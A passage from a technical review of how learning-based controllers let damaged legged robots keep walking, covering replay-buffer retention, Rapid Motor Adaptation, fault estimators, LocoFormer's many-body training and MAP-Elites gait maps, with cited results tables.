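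New transitions can also produce wrong value targets for a while. Even if r and s' are correct, V(s') initially comes from a network trained on the healthy robot, which may give the bad posture a value of 8 instead of 2, making the target 7.2. This error fades as SAC learns from the damaged robot, but old data in the buffer slows the correction. The same kind of error can lead a robot that plans with a frozen value function to choose bad actions.

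Discarding all the old data has a cost, too, because the robot then has little to learn from. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the trade-off with a simple estimation problem. A robot wants to estimate one property of its current body, such as how strongly a joint responds. It has n_old measurements from before the fault and n_new from after it, all with noise variance v, and the fault changed the property by M. The best weight to give the old average is

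β = (v/n_new) / (M² + v/n_old + v/n_new).

If v = 1 and the robot has 10,000 old measurements and 100 new ones, β is 0.99 when nothing has changed, about 0.50 when M = 0.1, and 0.01 when M = 1. Once the robot has 10,000 new measurements, β for M = 0.1 also falls to 0.01. Old data are therefore most useful just after a small fault, when the robot has few new measurements.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged Walker. Their main learning algorithm was DreamerV3, which trains a world model from a replay buffer. They compared training on the full buffer with training on only the newest 10,000 transitions (about 20 episodes). The table gives the average return after the change, with standard errors over five runs.

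| Change to the Walker | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| All motors at half strength | 177 ± 21 | 323 ± 30 |
| One motor dead | 232 ± 40 | 404 ± 34 |
| Strength alternating between full and half | 481 ± 17 | 290 ± 19 |
| No change | 936 ± 3 | 735 ± 27 |

Discarding old data helped after lasting, severe damage. It hurt when nothing had changed or when the motors kept regaining their original strength, as might happen with a loose connection. In a further set of runs, keeping only recent data lowered the return by 154 with the motors at 60% strength but raised it by 68 with the motors at 50%. A robot without a precise estimate of its motor strength could therefore easily make the wrong choice.

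Emptying the buffer once, when the fault occurred, worked better than continually discarding old data. In those runs, the return at half strength was 425 ± 66 after emptying the buffer, 288 ± 22 when keeping only the newest transitions, and 220 ± 21 with the full buffer. Keeping a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history gave only 128 ± 14, so a smaller buffer alone does not explain the benefit.

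Two results suggest that discarding old data is not always necessary. A method that kept a varied mix of old and new experience scored 387 with half-strength motors and 418 with one dead motor, which was at least as good as keeping only recent data. With a different learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, discarding old data after a motor died made almost no difference (+8 ± 15), though TD-MPC2 already scored about 800 with its full buffer, which left less to gain. Training on old transitions can produce wrong value estimates, but the harm depends on the algorithm and on what else is in the buffer.

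### From simulated faults to damaged robots

Grieco and colleagues changed PPO's exploration while keeping its networks, and Yang and colleagues changed the stored data while the world model kept learning. Neither study replicates Schoepp and colleagues' experiments. Each supports a plausible cause of harm, but neither tests all four combinations of old or new parameters with old or new data. For SAC in particular, it is unclear how much of the benefit of starting afresh comes from the new networks and how much from the empty buffer.

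Simulation is well suited to comparing these choices because researchers can test every method on the same fault many times. It is much less useful for estimating how long recovery would take on a real robot. Grieco and colleagues' simulated arms had relearned the task after 100 rounds, which contain 9.8 million steps. A single arm making 50 decisions a second would need more than two days to collect them. Their physical arm did not learn at all, and Schoepp and colleagues have so far only planned hardware trials.

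A simulated fall also does no damage. A real walking robot with new, random parameters would fall repeatedly before it learned to stand, and might break something else. Relearning in a simulator with the same fault and copying the new policy to the robot is safer, as Grieco and colleagues did with the locked joint, but it requires knowing what has broken.

The robot also has to decide when a fault is serious enough to discard anything. Yang and colleagues tried to base that decision on how strongly the joints responded to commands. Their method detected the drop to half strength within an episode of its onset in all five runs, but correctly chose to discard old data in only three. Over 24 recorded histories that included lasting and recurring changes, it picked the better option 19 times. The method used the complete recording of each run, which a robot would not have mid-task.

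*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more direct test of whether to keep the old parameters. At the start of a new task, the robot briefly tries its previous policy, a policy distilled from all earlier tasks and a random policy, then continues from whichever does best. This could detect an old policy that now performs worse than a random one. But the test measures only initial performance, and an old policy that starts slightly ahead may still be the one that stops improving.

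## Quadrupeds that estimate their own condition from recent motion

Relearning to walk after a fault takes far more steps than a damaged robot can safely attempt, so engineers can instead do all the learning in advance. They train one policy on many simulated bodies, along with a second network that estimates the robot's current physical condition from its last moments of motion. The policy can use this estimate to adjust within a fraction of a second, without either network changing its parameters. Such controllers have kept real robots walking with a locked or limp joint, but mostly after training on similar faults.

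### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*) for the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped with 12 motors. Several later fault-tolerant controllers build on this method. RMA trains a controller in two phases, both in simulation.

1. The simulator assigns each robot 17 physical parameters: the mass and position of its load, the strength of each motor, the friction of the ground and the local terrain height. An encoder network compresses them into a code z of eight numbers. The base policy receives z, the robot's state and its previous command, and outputs 12 target joint angles. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to contain whatever helps the policy earn reward.
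2. A real robot cannot read those parameters. A second network, the adaptation module, therefore takes the states and commands of the last 50 steps, or 0.5 seconds, and outputs an estimate ẑ. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², with the true z supplied by the simulator.

The module can estimate the robot's condition because the joints don't move exactly as the policy commands, and the difference depends on the body and the ground. During the second phase, the base policy uses the module's own estimates, which are random at first, so the module learns from robots that stumble as well as robots that walk smoothly.

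In simulated tests, this controller succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it was given the true code. A single policy trained to handle all the bodies without a code succeeded 62.4% of the time.

### Outside the training range

Training varied motor strength between 90% and 110% of nominal, and the tests varied it between 88% and 122%. Both ranges cover only modest differences between working motors. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the conditions the robot will encounter, and a knee at a quarter of its normal strength is well outside the training range.

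The adaptation module can only learn codes that the simulator provides as targets, and all of those came from bodies in the training range. The 17 parameters could describe a limp knee as a motor strength of zero, although no training robot had a limp knee, but none of them can describe a locked knee.

An unfamiliar fault can also look like a familiar condition. When a knee holds still under a load, it sags below its target angle by

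sag = load / (k·Kp),

where k is the motor's strength and Kp the controller's stiffness. With the A1's stiffness of 55 and a load of 5.5 newton-metres, a healthy knee sags by 0.1 radians. At a quarter of its strength it sags by 0.4 radians, exactly as a healthy knee would under four times the load. Weak motors in the training never increased the sag by more than about 11%, so the module had reason to associate a large sag with a heavy load. The other legs offer further clues, but the training gave the module little cause to use them for this purpose. It might give a weak knee and an overloaded one nearly the same code, even though the robot should take weight off a weak knee and push harder with an overloaded one.

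The module might instead output a code unlike any seen in training. The base policy has never acted on such a code, so its commands would be unpredictable.

A controller doesn't always fail outside its training range. The training loads went up to 6 kg, yet the real A1 carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. A heavier load probably changes the robot's motion in the same way as a lighter one, but to a greater degree. A joint that ignores its commands differs more from the training conditions.

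### Learning to walk on imperfect estimates

Even within the training range, the estimates contain errors. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* that these errors were a serious problem on Cassie, a two-legged robot that falls more easily than a four-legged one. Their simulator supplied 147 parameters, and about two seconds of motion did not contain enough information to determine the code precisely. The base policy had been trained only with correct codes.

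They added a third phase, A-RMA, in which they froze the adaptation module and continued training the base policy on its estimates. In simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds, this raised the mean time before a fall from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, compared with 14.2 when the policy had the true parameters. Each average covers only ten episodes, so 14.0 and 14.2 are hard to tell apart, but the extra phase seems to have recovered most of the loss from using estimates. However, it prepares the policy for the module's errors on bodies from the training range, not for the errors an unfamiliar fault would cause.

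The general arrangement is called teacher-student training. The teacher encodes information that only the simulator has, and the student learns to reproduce the code from the robot's own sensors. Mousa, Karavis and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAR* that regression is a poor way to train the student, because the teacher's code may depend on things the student cannot sense, such as the shape of the ground ahead. If several conditions fit the same recent motion, the student outputs roughly the average of their codes, much as the retrieval network did near a joint stop.

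Their student instead predicts the teacher's next code. Training pulls the prediction towards the right code and pushes it away from the codes for robots in other conditions. They report 42.2% less error than existing methods in unfamiliar conditions. But their work concerns terrain, friction and load, so it is unclear whether the advantage extends to broken joints.

### Adding locked joints to the training

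The simplest way to prepare a student for faults is to include them in its training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Saving the Limping*, did this for locked joints on the Unitree A1. In each simulated episode, one random joint locked at a random moment, at whatever angle it had reached, with a little play. The teacher received a flag that identified the joint. The policy received a blend of the two codes,

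z′ = αẑ + (1 − α)z,

and α rose from 0 to 1 during training. The policy thus started with the teacher's code and gradually got used to the student's, without a separate third phase.

On the real robot, Liu and colleagues locked joints either by restricting the commanded angle in software, which works for any joint, or by fitting a 3D-printed bracket that physically blocked the calf joint. The table gives survival time as a share of the 20-second limit.

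| Controller | Hip, software | Thigh, software | Calf, software | Calf, bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with locked joints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained without them | 100% | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Manufacturer's controller | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence of how a controller like RMA handles a fault it never trained on. The controller in that row was trained with random loads, ground friction and motor strength, yet it lasted only about a second with the calf locked in software. Adding locked joints to the training solved the problem in these tests. The resulting controller kept walking with several joints locked, although it had trained with only one locked at a time.

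Rougher ground was much more difficult. In simulated tests on slopes and among obstacles, the controller trained with locked joints survived for an average of 56.5% of the time limit, compared with 44.7% for the one trained without them.

The software lock and the bracket also gave different results for the same joint. The untrained controller lasted 5% of the time with one and 35% with the other. With the software lock, the joint sometimes overshot its limits, and the motor produced less torque than against the bracket. The bracket was also in place from the start of the run, whereas the software lock could take effect mid-walk. Results from software faults may therefore be a poor guide to how long a robot would survive the mechanical fault.

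### Inferring a fault without naming it

Some newer controllers still infer the fault implicitly, as part of a code that has no separate entry for each joint. For Kyon, the 68 kg robot, Gravina and colleagues trained the teacher and the student at the same time. The value network encodes the simulator's hidden information, including which joint has failed, in 32 numbers. The policy's own encoder learns to reproduce those numbers from three successive readings.

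The researchers trained the policy on power loss in one joint and tested it on the same fault. Each of 1,024 simulated robots lost power in a random joint after five seconds and then had up to 20 more seconds to walk. Knee faults were generally the hardest. After a knee fault, the robot often walked on three legs, while after a hip fault it could still use the affected leg for balance. They had not programmed either response. On the real Kyon, they cut the torque of the rear-left knee to zero in software, and the robot kept walking on flat ground.

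*Contrastive Forward Prediction Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Legged Robots* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy a prediction error as an additional input. A forward model predicts the robot's next state from its current state and command, and a second network compares the prediction with what happened. An auxiliary model that no longer fits the body is useful in this method because its errors indicate that something has changed. The policy still has to learn how to respond to them, though, and a slippery floor can presumably cause large errors too.

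Fu and colleagues' project page shows a real six-legged robot walking on flat ground and grass. In one test they set the torque of both middle thigh joints to zero. They also report that their robots adapted to locked joints without having trained on them. According to Deep Paper, a website that summarises research, the training mainly used limp joints. The site gives a speed-tracking error of 0.120 with the left front thigh locked, against 0.616 for DreamWaQ, an earlier controller that also infers hidden conditions from recent motion. These two figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than the others in this section.

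### Diagnosing the faulty joint or leg

An explicit estimator outputs the fault itself. *FT-WBC* uses one on a Unitree Go2 robot with an arm on its back. The estimator takes five time steps of motion and gives the probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty. It identified the right joint within about 0.05 seconds of a fault. With one joint at 10% of its strength, the robot survived 91.8% of simulated trials on average, compared with 67.7% when the leg policy had no estimate. With the joint completely limp, it survived 80.8% with the estimate and 52.5% without it.

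*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses four policies, called experts, for the Go2: one for a healthy robot, one for a failed left front leg, one for a failed left hind leg, and one for the failure of both hind legs. A diagnostic network selects one expert based on the robot's recent motion. Training and testing covered the same four conditions.

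Across 8,192 simulated robots, the experts earned higher rewards than a single policy under all three faults, and about the same on healthy robots. The advantage was greatest with both hind legs disabled, when the robot has to drag its body. Experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single policy with 128. With both hind legs deactivated, a real Go2 pulled itself across flat ground. It later crossed rocky terrain with one hind leg deactivated.

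This approach needs many more simulated robots as the list of faults grows, because each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues used about 4,096 simulated robots per condition. At that rate, training separate experts for the healthy robot, each single joint and each pair of joints would require 79 experts and about 324,000 simulated robots. Sharing more parameters between the experts or exploiting the robot's left-right symmetry would reduce the number of simulated robots.

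*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) represents each joint's condition as a health value h between 0 and 1 instead of using fault categories. An estimator called HealthNet computes these values from the last ten steps, and the policy receives them along with its usual observations. The policy trains on HealthNet's estimates rather than the true values, so it encounters estimation errors during training.

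They tested the method only in simulation, on robots with one to eight degraded joints. The table gives average returns.

| Robot and ground | Trained on healthy robots | Trained on degraded robots, no health estimate | Trained on degraded robots, with health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Go2, rough | 18.01 | 20.46 | 27.88 |
| Cassie, flat | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
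| Cassie, rough | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |

Training on degraded robots helped only a little by itself, and adding the health estimate helped much more. Each result is an average over three training runs.

The simulated fault is milder than it sounds, however. On these two robots, the policy's command a sets an offset from a default joint angle q₀, and the fault shrinks that offset:

target = q₀ + s·h·a,

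where s is a fixed scale. The motor keeps its full strength. If h is 0.5, the policy can restore the original target by doubling its command, within the permitted range. If h is 0, the motor holds the joint firmly at its default angle, so the leg can still carry weight, unlike one with a limp joint. This makes the good results with up to eight degraded joints less surprising, and it leaves open how well the method would handle motors that really had lost their power.

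### Is an explicit estimate better?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should identify its fault. Kumar, Fu and colleagues tried estimating all 17 physical parameters directly, and the robot succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% when they used the learned code. They concluded that explicit estimation is difficult and unnecessary. Different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, and the policy needs only enough information to choose a good action.

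Zhang and colleagues object that such a code has no clear connection to individual joints, so it does little to help the policy shift work from weak joints to strong ones. When they replaced the separate health values with one overall number, performance fell to 82.3% of the full method's. Without any health input, it fell to 74.6%.

These results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, since explicit estimates could work poorly for small differences between healthy robots but well for serious faults. A motor at 95% of its strength barely changes the robot's motion over half a second of walking, so an estimator that has to recover 17 such values will make many errors. A motor that loses nearly all its strength changes the motion far more.

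None of the newer experiments directly compares explicit health estimates with learned codes. Zhang and colleagues removed the health estimate without replacing it with a learned code, so they showed that an estimate helps but not that it has to be explicit. *FT-WBC* also used a leg policy with no estimate as its comparison. Turrisi and colleagues added a diagnosis and split the policy into experts at the same time, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis. A fair comparison would use the same robot, training faults and length of history for both kinds of estimator, then test them on familiar and unfamiliar faults.

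An advantage of explicit estimates is that an operator can read one and decide to bring the robot home, or check it against the joint that actually failed.

### When the estimate is wrong

A policy trained to rely on an estimate can do worse without it than a policy that never had one. With its adaptation module switched off, RMA succeeded in 52.1% of simulated trials, about ten percentage points below the policy trained without an estimate. Outdated estimates are harmful too. When Kumar, Li and colleagues froze Cassie's estimate after the first time step, the mean time before a fall dropped from 14.0 to 7.1 seconds. The simulator kept changing the conditions during each episode, and the first estimate was based on very little motion.

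The consequences of a wrong estimate also depend on how the policy uses it. If HealthNet outputs 0.4 for a joint whose health is 0.5, the policy's commands will probably be only slightly off. Choosing between experts is riskier, because a small change in the diagnosis can switch the robot to a different policy. If the diagnostic network mistook a healthy robot for one with two failed hind legs, the robot could drop to the ground and start dragging itself. Turrisi and colleagues did not test wrong diagnoses. Blending the experts according to the probability of each fault might make the switch less abrupt, but a mixture of walking and dragging could work worse than either.

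One module in *FT-WBC* changes the robot's posture to take load off the faulty leg while the arm is reaching for something. With the front-left calf joint at a quarter of its strength, this lowered the leg's share of the load from 30.3% to 20.0%. If the estimator identified the wrong leg, the module would relieve a healthy leg instead, and the weak one might have to carry more.

A broken sensor could easily cause this kind of mistake. If a joint's position sensor freezes, its reading stays constant whatever the policy commands, as it would if the joint had locked. An estimator trained only on motor faults cannot identify the sensor fault. An implicit code has the same problem because it depends on the same readings, but an operator would find its error harder to notice.

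### How unfamiliar were the "unseen" faults?

Researchers sometimes say a controller can handle faults it has never seen. The table shows how similar the test faults were to the training faults.

| Source | Robot | Faults in training | Faults in tests | Fault on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Unitree A1 | One locked joint | One or several locked joints | Bracket on the calf; limits in software |
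| Fu and colleagues | Four- and six-legged robots | Mainly limp joints | Limp and locked joints | Torque set to zero |
| *FT-WBC* | Go2 with an arm | Weakened joints | Weakened, limp and locked joints | Loss of power in a leg joint |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Go2 | One or two failed legs | The same | Legs deactivated |
| Gravina and colleagues | Kyon | One weak or limp joint | One limp joint | Torque set to zero in software |
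| Zhang and colleagues | Go2, Cassie | Joints with reduced commands | The same, in one to eight joints | None |

In four of the six cases, the tests used the same kind of fault as the training. The clearest departure is training on weak or limp joints and testing on locked ones. Locking a joint does change the dynamics, but with both kinds of fault one joint stops following its commands while the others work normally, so a policy that has learned to rely less on a limp joint already has part of the right response to a locked one.

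A locked joint may also be the easier fault, because the leg can still support the robot. *FT-WBC*'s robot survived 80.8% of trials with limp joints and 91.1% with locked ones. The high figure for locked joints may therefore reflect the mildness of the fault as much as the controller's ability to generalise. Comparing the controller with a second copy trained on locked joints as well would show how much leaving them out of training reduced survival.

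These tests also did not change the robot's shape. A policy that copes with a locked calf has been trained on a leg at the wrong angle, but not on one that has lost its lower half and no longer reaches the ground.

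## A controller trained on 100,000 simulated bodies

An adaptation module learns to estimate only the properties that its designers chose to vary. To avoid needing one, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single network on about 100,000 simulated robots. The network received no description of the body it controlled and adjusted to each body using a long memory of its motion. Real robots running this network walked with a locked knee and with their lower legs cut off. The evidence that it can control unfamiliar bodies is strong in simulation, but the evidence about faults on real robots consists mostly of demonstrations. A separate estimator may still be the better choice when engineers know the robot and can guess what will break.

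### Generating the robots

A program generated the training robots, which were quadrupeds, bipeds, and wheeled versions of both. It varied their joints and joint order, masses, inertia, control gains, and joint limits. None of the robots copied a commercial model, and some real robots have features that the program could not produce. For example, the Berkeley Humanoid has angled axes at two of its hip joints, while the generated bipeds had at most one such joint.

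The policy always outputs target angles for the same large set of joints, and each robot uses the ones it has. If a robot loses its knees, the network's output format stays the same and the knee commands have no effect.

Liu and colleagues argue against giving the policy each robot's measurements, because every robot would have to be measured carefully and the measurements would become inaccurate as parts wear.

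### Learning from a fall

In ordinary training, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the next one starts with an empty memory. In LocoFormer's training, an episode contains several trials on the same body, and the memory survives each fall. The policy maximises

J = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) · r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where i counts the trials, t counts the steps within a trial, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the total length of the earlier trials. The discount therefore carries on through a fall instead of starting again. If the first trial lasts 100 steps and γ is 0.99, the first reward of the second trial still counts for 37% of an immediate one. A policy can raise J by using what happened before a fall to walk better after it. If the sum stopped at the fall, training would not reward this.

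In each episode, the policy had a random number of seconds to make as many attempts as it could, followed by a final trial. Liu and colleagues trained it with PPO, starting with short trials and little time to adapt, then extending both. The parameters stay fixed after training, so any later improvement comes from the contents of the memory. Researchers call this in-context learning, by analogy with language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

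### How far back the memory reaches

A Transformer is a network that processes a sequence using attention, which lets each step use information from the steps before it. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a problem for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. Liu and colleagues used a variant, Transformer-XL, that divides the past into segments of 128 steps. Each layer takes as input the previous layer's output for the current segment and for the segment before it, which the program has stored.

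With one layer, the network can use information from the current segment and one earlier segment. A second layer reads stored outputs that already contain information from the segment before that, so each layer extends the reach by one segment. Six layers give

(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps,

or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. Rapid Motor Adaptation used half a second.

Those 18 seconds are an upper limit. On a real robot, the program can directly read only the latest 255 steps, or 5.1 seconds, and older information has to pass through several layers. Training also doesn't send corrections back into stored segments, so the network learns to read its old outputs but isn't directly trained in what to store for later.

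### Ten unfamiliar robots in simulation

The main test used simulated versions of ten real robots that were not in the training set. Each robot tried to cross rough ground to a random goal in 1,000 simulations, and a score of 1 meant it covered the whole distance. The A1 has four legs, and the TRON1 is a biped without ankle joints.

| Controller | Average of ten robots | A1 | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|---|
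| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given the body's description, with a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer came close to the specialists without having seen any of these robots. The recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size running summary, did badly with the same training, so training on varied bodies was not enough by itself.

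It is harder to tell how much the long memory contributed, because the Transformer with a description differed from LocoFormer in two ways. It knew the robot's geometry, and it remembered only 1.3 seconds. It matched LocoFormer on the A1 but failed on the TRON1. A version with both the description and the long memory would show whether the description adds anything, and a version with neither would show how much the memory matters. The comparison also lacks a controller with a separate adaptation module, which LocoFormer is meant to make unnecessary.

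The network seems to form its own estimate of the body. Liu and colleagues recorded its internal activity while it controlled four humanoid designs. The activity was similar for all four during the first second, but by five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each design. The estimator is arguably now part of the policy, and it is trained only through the reward.

Liu and colleagues also doubled the ranges of the randomized physical parameters and measured how long generated robots stayed up during six-second runs. Robots in all four families stayed up longer when they had more time to adapt first, and even a short period helped substantially. The memory therefore remains useful somewhat outside the training range. But if a parameter varies evenly over a doubled range with the same centre, half of its values still fall inside the original range. With ten independent parameters,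 nearly every robot has at least one unfamiliar value, but about half of its values are familiar, so this is a different kind of change from a broken leg.

### Faults on real robots

All the physical tests used the same network, with no further training. Neither the paper nor Skild AI's own account, *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), gives the number of attempts or successes. All three researchers work at Skild AI, which develops robot control models commercially.

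In the first test, the researchers locked one knee of a walking Unitree Go2 by replacing its target angle with a constant. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. None of the training robots had three legs. A wheeled quadruped also kept moving with one or two legs locked.

They also disabled the wheels of a Go2-W while it was rolling. The robot switched to a walking gait, then went back to rolling when the wheels worked again. They don't report how long it took to recover. They describe the wheels as locked, but they disabled them by setting the control gains to zero, which would normally remove the motors' torque and leave the wheels free to spin, so it isn't clear which fault the robot faced. Training had included quadrupeds with and without wheels, so the robot may only have needed to switch between two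 ways of moving it had already learned.

With stilts attached, the legs were much longer relative to the body than in any training robot. The robot took a few unsteady steps before it walked stably, but again no exact time is reported.

The most severe test removed the robot's lower legs, and with them four joints. The robot stepped in place at first, then adapted by swinging its thighs widely to move forward. Adapting took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's text and Skild AI, but "tens of seconds" according to a figure caption in the same paper. A specialist controller flipped the robot over.

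Finally, the researchers stood a quadruped on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors and each touch the ground at a single point. It fell on its first trial. They kept the record of the failure in its memory, and on the third trial it walked stably and withstood pushes.

This last result is the most interesting because a fall normally ends the experiment. It is also difficult to interpret without a control, since a robot that gets three attempts may succeed on the third by luck or because it started in a slightly better position. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that separate the benefits of retained experience from other causes of improvement. Here that would mean repeating the sequence many times, keeping the memory after each fall in half the runs and erasing it in the others. The simulated TRON1 also failed in early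 trials and improved in later ones, which makes it more plausible that retained experience helped.

### When the body changes mid-walk

The *LocoFormer* project page reports that the controller sometimes adapts too slowly to a sudden change, partly because each robot's shape and some of its physical properties, such as its centre of mass, stayed fixed throughout a training episode.

This matters for hardware faults because everything in the memory during training came from the current body, so training did little to teach the policy that old evidence can become wrong. When a knee locks mid-walk, the memory is full of timesteps from an undamaged robot. After 2.5 seconds, about half of the 255 directly readable timesteps still come from before the fault. A replay buffer filled by the undamaged robot causes a similar problem, but here the problem clears within seconds.

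The locked knee shows that the policy can sometimes cope with such a mixture. Training on robots that break mid-episode might improve its response and would be easy to add. According to the project page, starting a new trial after the fall also helps, but the fall may damage a heavy robot.

### What the wide training range does and doesn't show

It is unclear how far these faults were from the training data. No training robot had three legs, but the program varied joint limits and control gains widely. A knee with a very narrow range behaves almost like a locked one, and a joint with very low gains resembles one with a weak motor. Liu and colleagues describe the ranges as much wider than usual but don't give the numbers. If some training robots had nearly immobile knees, a locked knee was only a modest change from the training data. The stilts and the missing lower legs are better evidence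 of generalisation, because they gave the robot proportions outside the range the program generated.

Training on so many bodies also took about 500 times as much computation as training a specialist. That averages 0.005 days per robot instead of one day, but someone who owns a single type of robot benefits from the other 99,999 only if training on them helps that robot keep working after damage. A smaller training run of 28 hours still produced clear signs of adaptation, so the full run may not be necessary.

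### Comparison with a separate estimator

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), an outside group, compared the two approaches on a smaller scale in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They trained a policy that receives a description of the Go2's body, and a separate network that estimates the joint limits and the trunk's mass from 0.4 seconds of motion. In simulation, they compared this system with a policy that, like LocoFormer, maps the motion history directly to commands. The direct policy generally did worse when the body had changed.

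This was not a replication of LocoFormer, because the direct policy controlled only one type of robot and apparently used the same short history as the estimator, whereas LocoFormer depends on a long one. The result does suggest that mapping history directly to commands has no advantage without LocoFormer's scale. Li and colleagues also found that their estimates stopped improving once the history exceeded about one second. A long memory may be useful mainly for working out an unknown body, and less for detecting one change in a known body.

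They then tested the estimator on a real Go2, with ten trials per condition. The comparison policy assumed an unchanged body.

| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Front-right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

These results look less impressive than LocoFormer's videos, but they include the failures. Although the estimator had trained on the same two kinds of change, the robot failed in seven of ten trials with the more severe restriction. One successful run with a locked knee is therefore weak evidence of how often LocoFormer would succeed.

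*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) objects more generally that Transformers that adapt from their history learn correlations without a model that predicts the robot's dynamics. A policy can work well on correlations, but LocoFormer outputs only joint targets, so an operator has no predicted motion to compare with the actual motion to find the broken part. Its internal activity may contain information about the fault, since it distinguishes one body from another, but Liu and colleagues did not try to extract a diagnosis from it.

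### Competing controllers and a successor

Most other controllers for many bodies receive a description of the robot. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained one such controller on 50 robots and up to 10 million variations of them in about 40 hours on a single graphics processor. It controlled two unfamiliar real quadrupeds very well, but an unfamiliar humanoid, the Booster T1, regularly fell when turning or walking backwards.

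*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports success counts, which LocoFormer does not. The researchers locked all the joints of one leg on two real four-legged robots and sent them along a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes and steps. The robots finished all 20 trials in which the disabled leg was one that had also been disabled in training, and 7 of the 10 in which it was not. In the failures, a foot caught on a branch or a raised edge. Training had mostly simulated a disabled leg by removing it, so the controller had limited experience of carrying a locked leg's dead weight. Oh and colleagues conclude that their controller is reliable only within the range of body shapes it trained on.

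A description of the robot's body can go out of date. If a leg locks during a walk, PolyMorph's policy still has the layout of a four-legged robot until someone or something corrects it. The trials did not test this case, and a robot that had to correct its own description would again need a fault estimator.

*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy that walked on seven real humanoids and earned about 85% of the specialist policies' return on twelve simulated ones. Some of the training robots had fixed joints in the waist, arms or head, but none had fixed leg joints, and the paper reports no tests with faults. *DexFormer* (2026) applies LocoFormer's approach to robot hands, also without a separate adaptation module.

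Skild AI's next model, S1, does not yet add evidence about broken hardware. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, reports that S1 learns tasks such as making coffee from a video of a person doing them. The video goes into the model's context, which in LocoFormer held the record of its falls. Deepak Pathak, the company's chief executive and a LocoFormer co-author, told Wessling that the results with broken limbs came from an earlier version and that the company had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids.

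## A six-legged robot that searches a precomputed map of gaits

Engineers can store thousands of gaits and let a robot try a few of them after damage, instead of training one controller to adjust itself. Cully, Clune and colleagues did this with a six-legged, 18-motor robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, appeared in *Nature* in 2015, and researchers are still extending it. It relies on a map that lists each gait with its speed in a simulation of the intact robot. Damage makes many of those speeds badly wrong, but the real robot typically found a usable gait in about a minute because it tests gaits before adopting one. The method fails when no gait in the map suits the damage, and can fail when the map lists speeds that are too low for the gaits that would work.

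### Filling the map

Each gait is a fixed rhythm of leg movements that doesn't respond to the sensors. It has 36 settings, six per leg, which control how far and when each leg swings and lifts. Each setting has 21 possible values, so there are far too many combinations to test. Most of them barely move the robot.

Cully and colleagues searched them with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It classifies a gait by the share of time each of the six feet spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the map holds at most one gait in each. The program starts with 400 random gaits, then repeats three steps:

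1. Copy a randomly chosen gait from the map, giving each setting a 5% chance of changing.
2. Simulate the copy on the intact robot for five seconds, recording its speed and foot contacts.
3. Find the cell that matches the foot contacts. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or holds a slower gait, and otherwise discard it.

After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. Engineers need to build it only once for each robot design.

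MAP-Elites compares gaits only within a cell, so it keeps a slower gait that hardly uses the left middle leg. That gait may be the best choice if the leg breaks, but an ordinary search for the fastest gait would discard it. Copying good gaits also works better than generating random ones. With 20 million simulations each, MAP-Elites filled 83% of the cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random generation filled 55% with gaits averaging 0.06. Mouret and Clune present the algorithm more generally in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), as a way to find the best solution at every point of a user-defined space.

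### Searching after damage

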